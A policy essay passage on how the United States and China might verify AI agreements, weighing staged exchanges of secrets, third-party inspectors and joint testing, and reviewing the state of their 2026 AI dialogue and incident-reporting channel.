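A state could open its systems first and hope that its rival follows, but the rival may accept the information and give nothing back. In 1986 the Soviet Union let private American scientists install earthquake sensors near its main nuclear test site to confirm that it had stopped testing. The effort showed that such monitoring was possible, but it didn't bring the matching pause that Soviet leaders wanted. The United States continued testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. In AI, a state that opens first may also show its rival that the race is close, which could make the rival less careful.

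Exchanging secrets in stages limits what a state loses if its rival stops reciprocating. If each state has secrets worth 100 to the other and they trade them in ten equal steps, that loss is only 10. But equal steps are difficult to arrange when one state can explain parts of its model and the other has only test scores. Either state can also complete the steps that reveal little and quit before the one that reveals the most. If each step took three months, the exchange would last two and a half years, and the model inspected at the start would be obsolete before the end.

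A third party could inspect both sides and report only whether each was complying. This avoids the trade-off if both sides trust the monitor, but such trust is fragile. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA infiltrated United Nations inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. A monitor who knew the secrets of American and Chinese AI laboratories would be an even more attractive target for spies. The monitor would need to know less if a jointly guarded computer did the testing.

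If two states understand their AI unequally, opening their systems to each other in stages looks like the best way to start, provided that the early stages don't depend on interpretability. For example, they could count chips at a few declared sites before anyone examined an unreleased model. It makes sense for a state to share information before its rival does when revealing it would do the state little harm, as with a report of an accident that might spread.

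### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they haven't announced any way to verify a promise about AI. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal left out controls on chip exports.

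Five days later, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a nearly identical Chinese statement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody has explained which incidents would count or what a warning would contain.

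Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that neither the dialogue nor the channel includes verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and make accidental escalation less likely. They could still be useful. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first agreements to limit strategic weapons.

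Bessent raised expectations slightly before the November summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. It also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

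The summit produced loose promises about AI guardrails and human control. Bessent's account of the summit, as AsiaOne reports it, doesn't mention inspection or exchanging testing practices, though officials may have discussed both in private. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

An exchange of testing practices between the United States and China would need engineers on both sides. When the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Engineers could start by running each other's tests on models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and comparing the results. Neither side would have to reveal an unreleased model, and both would learn whether their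 tests agree before relying on them for anything secret.
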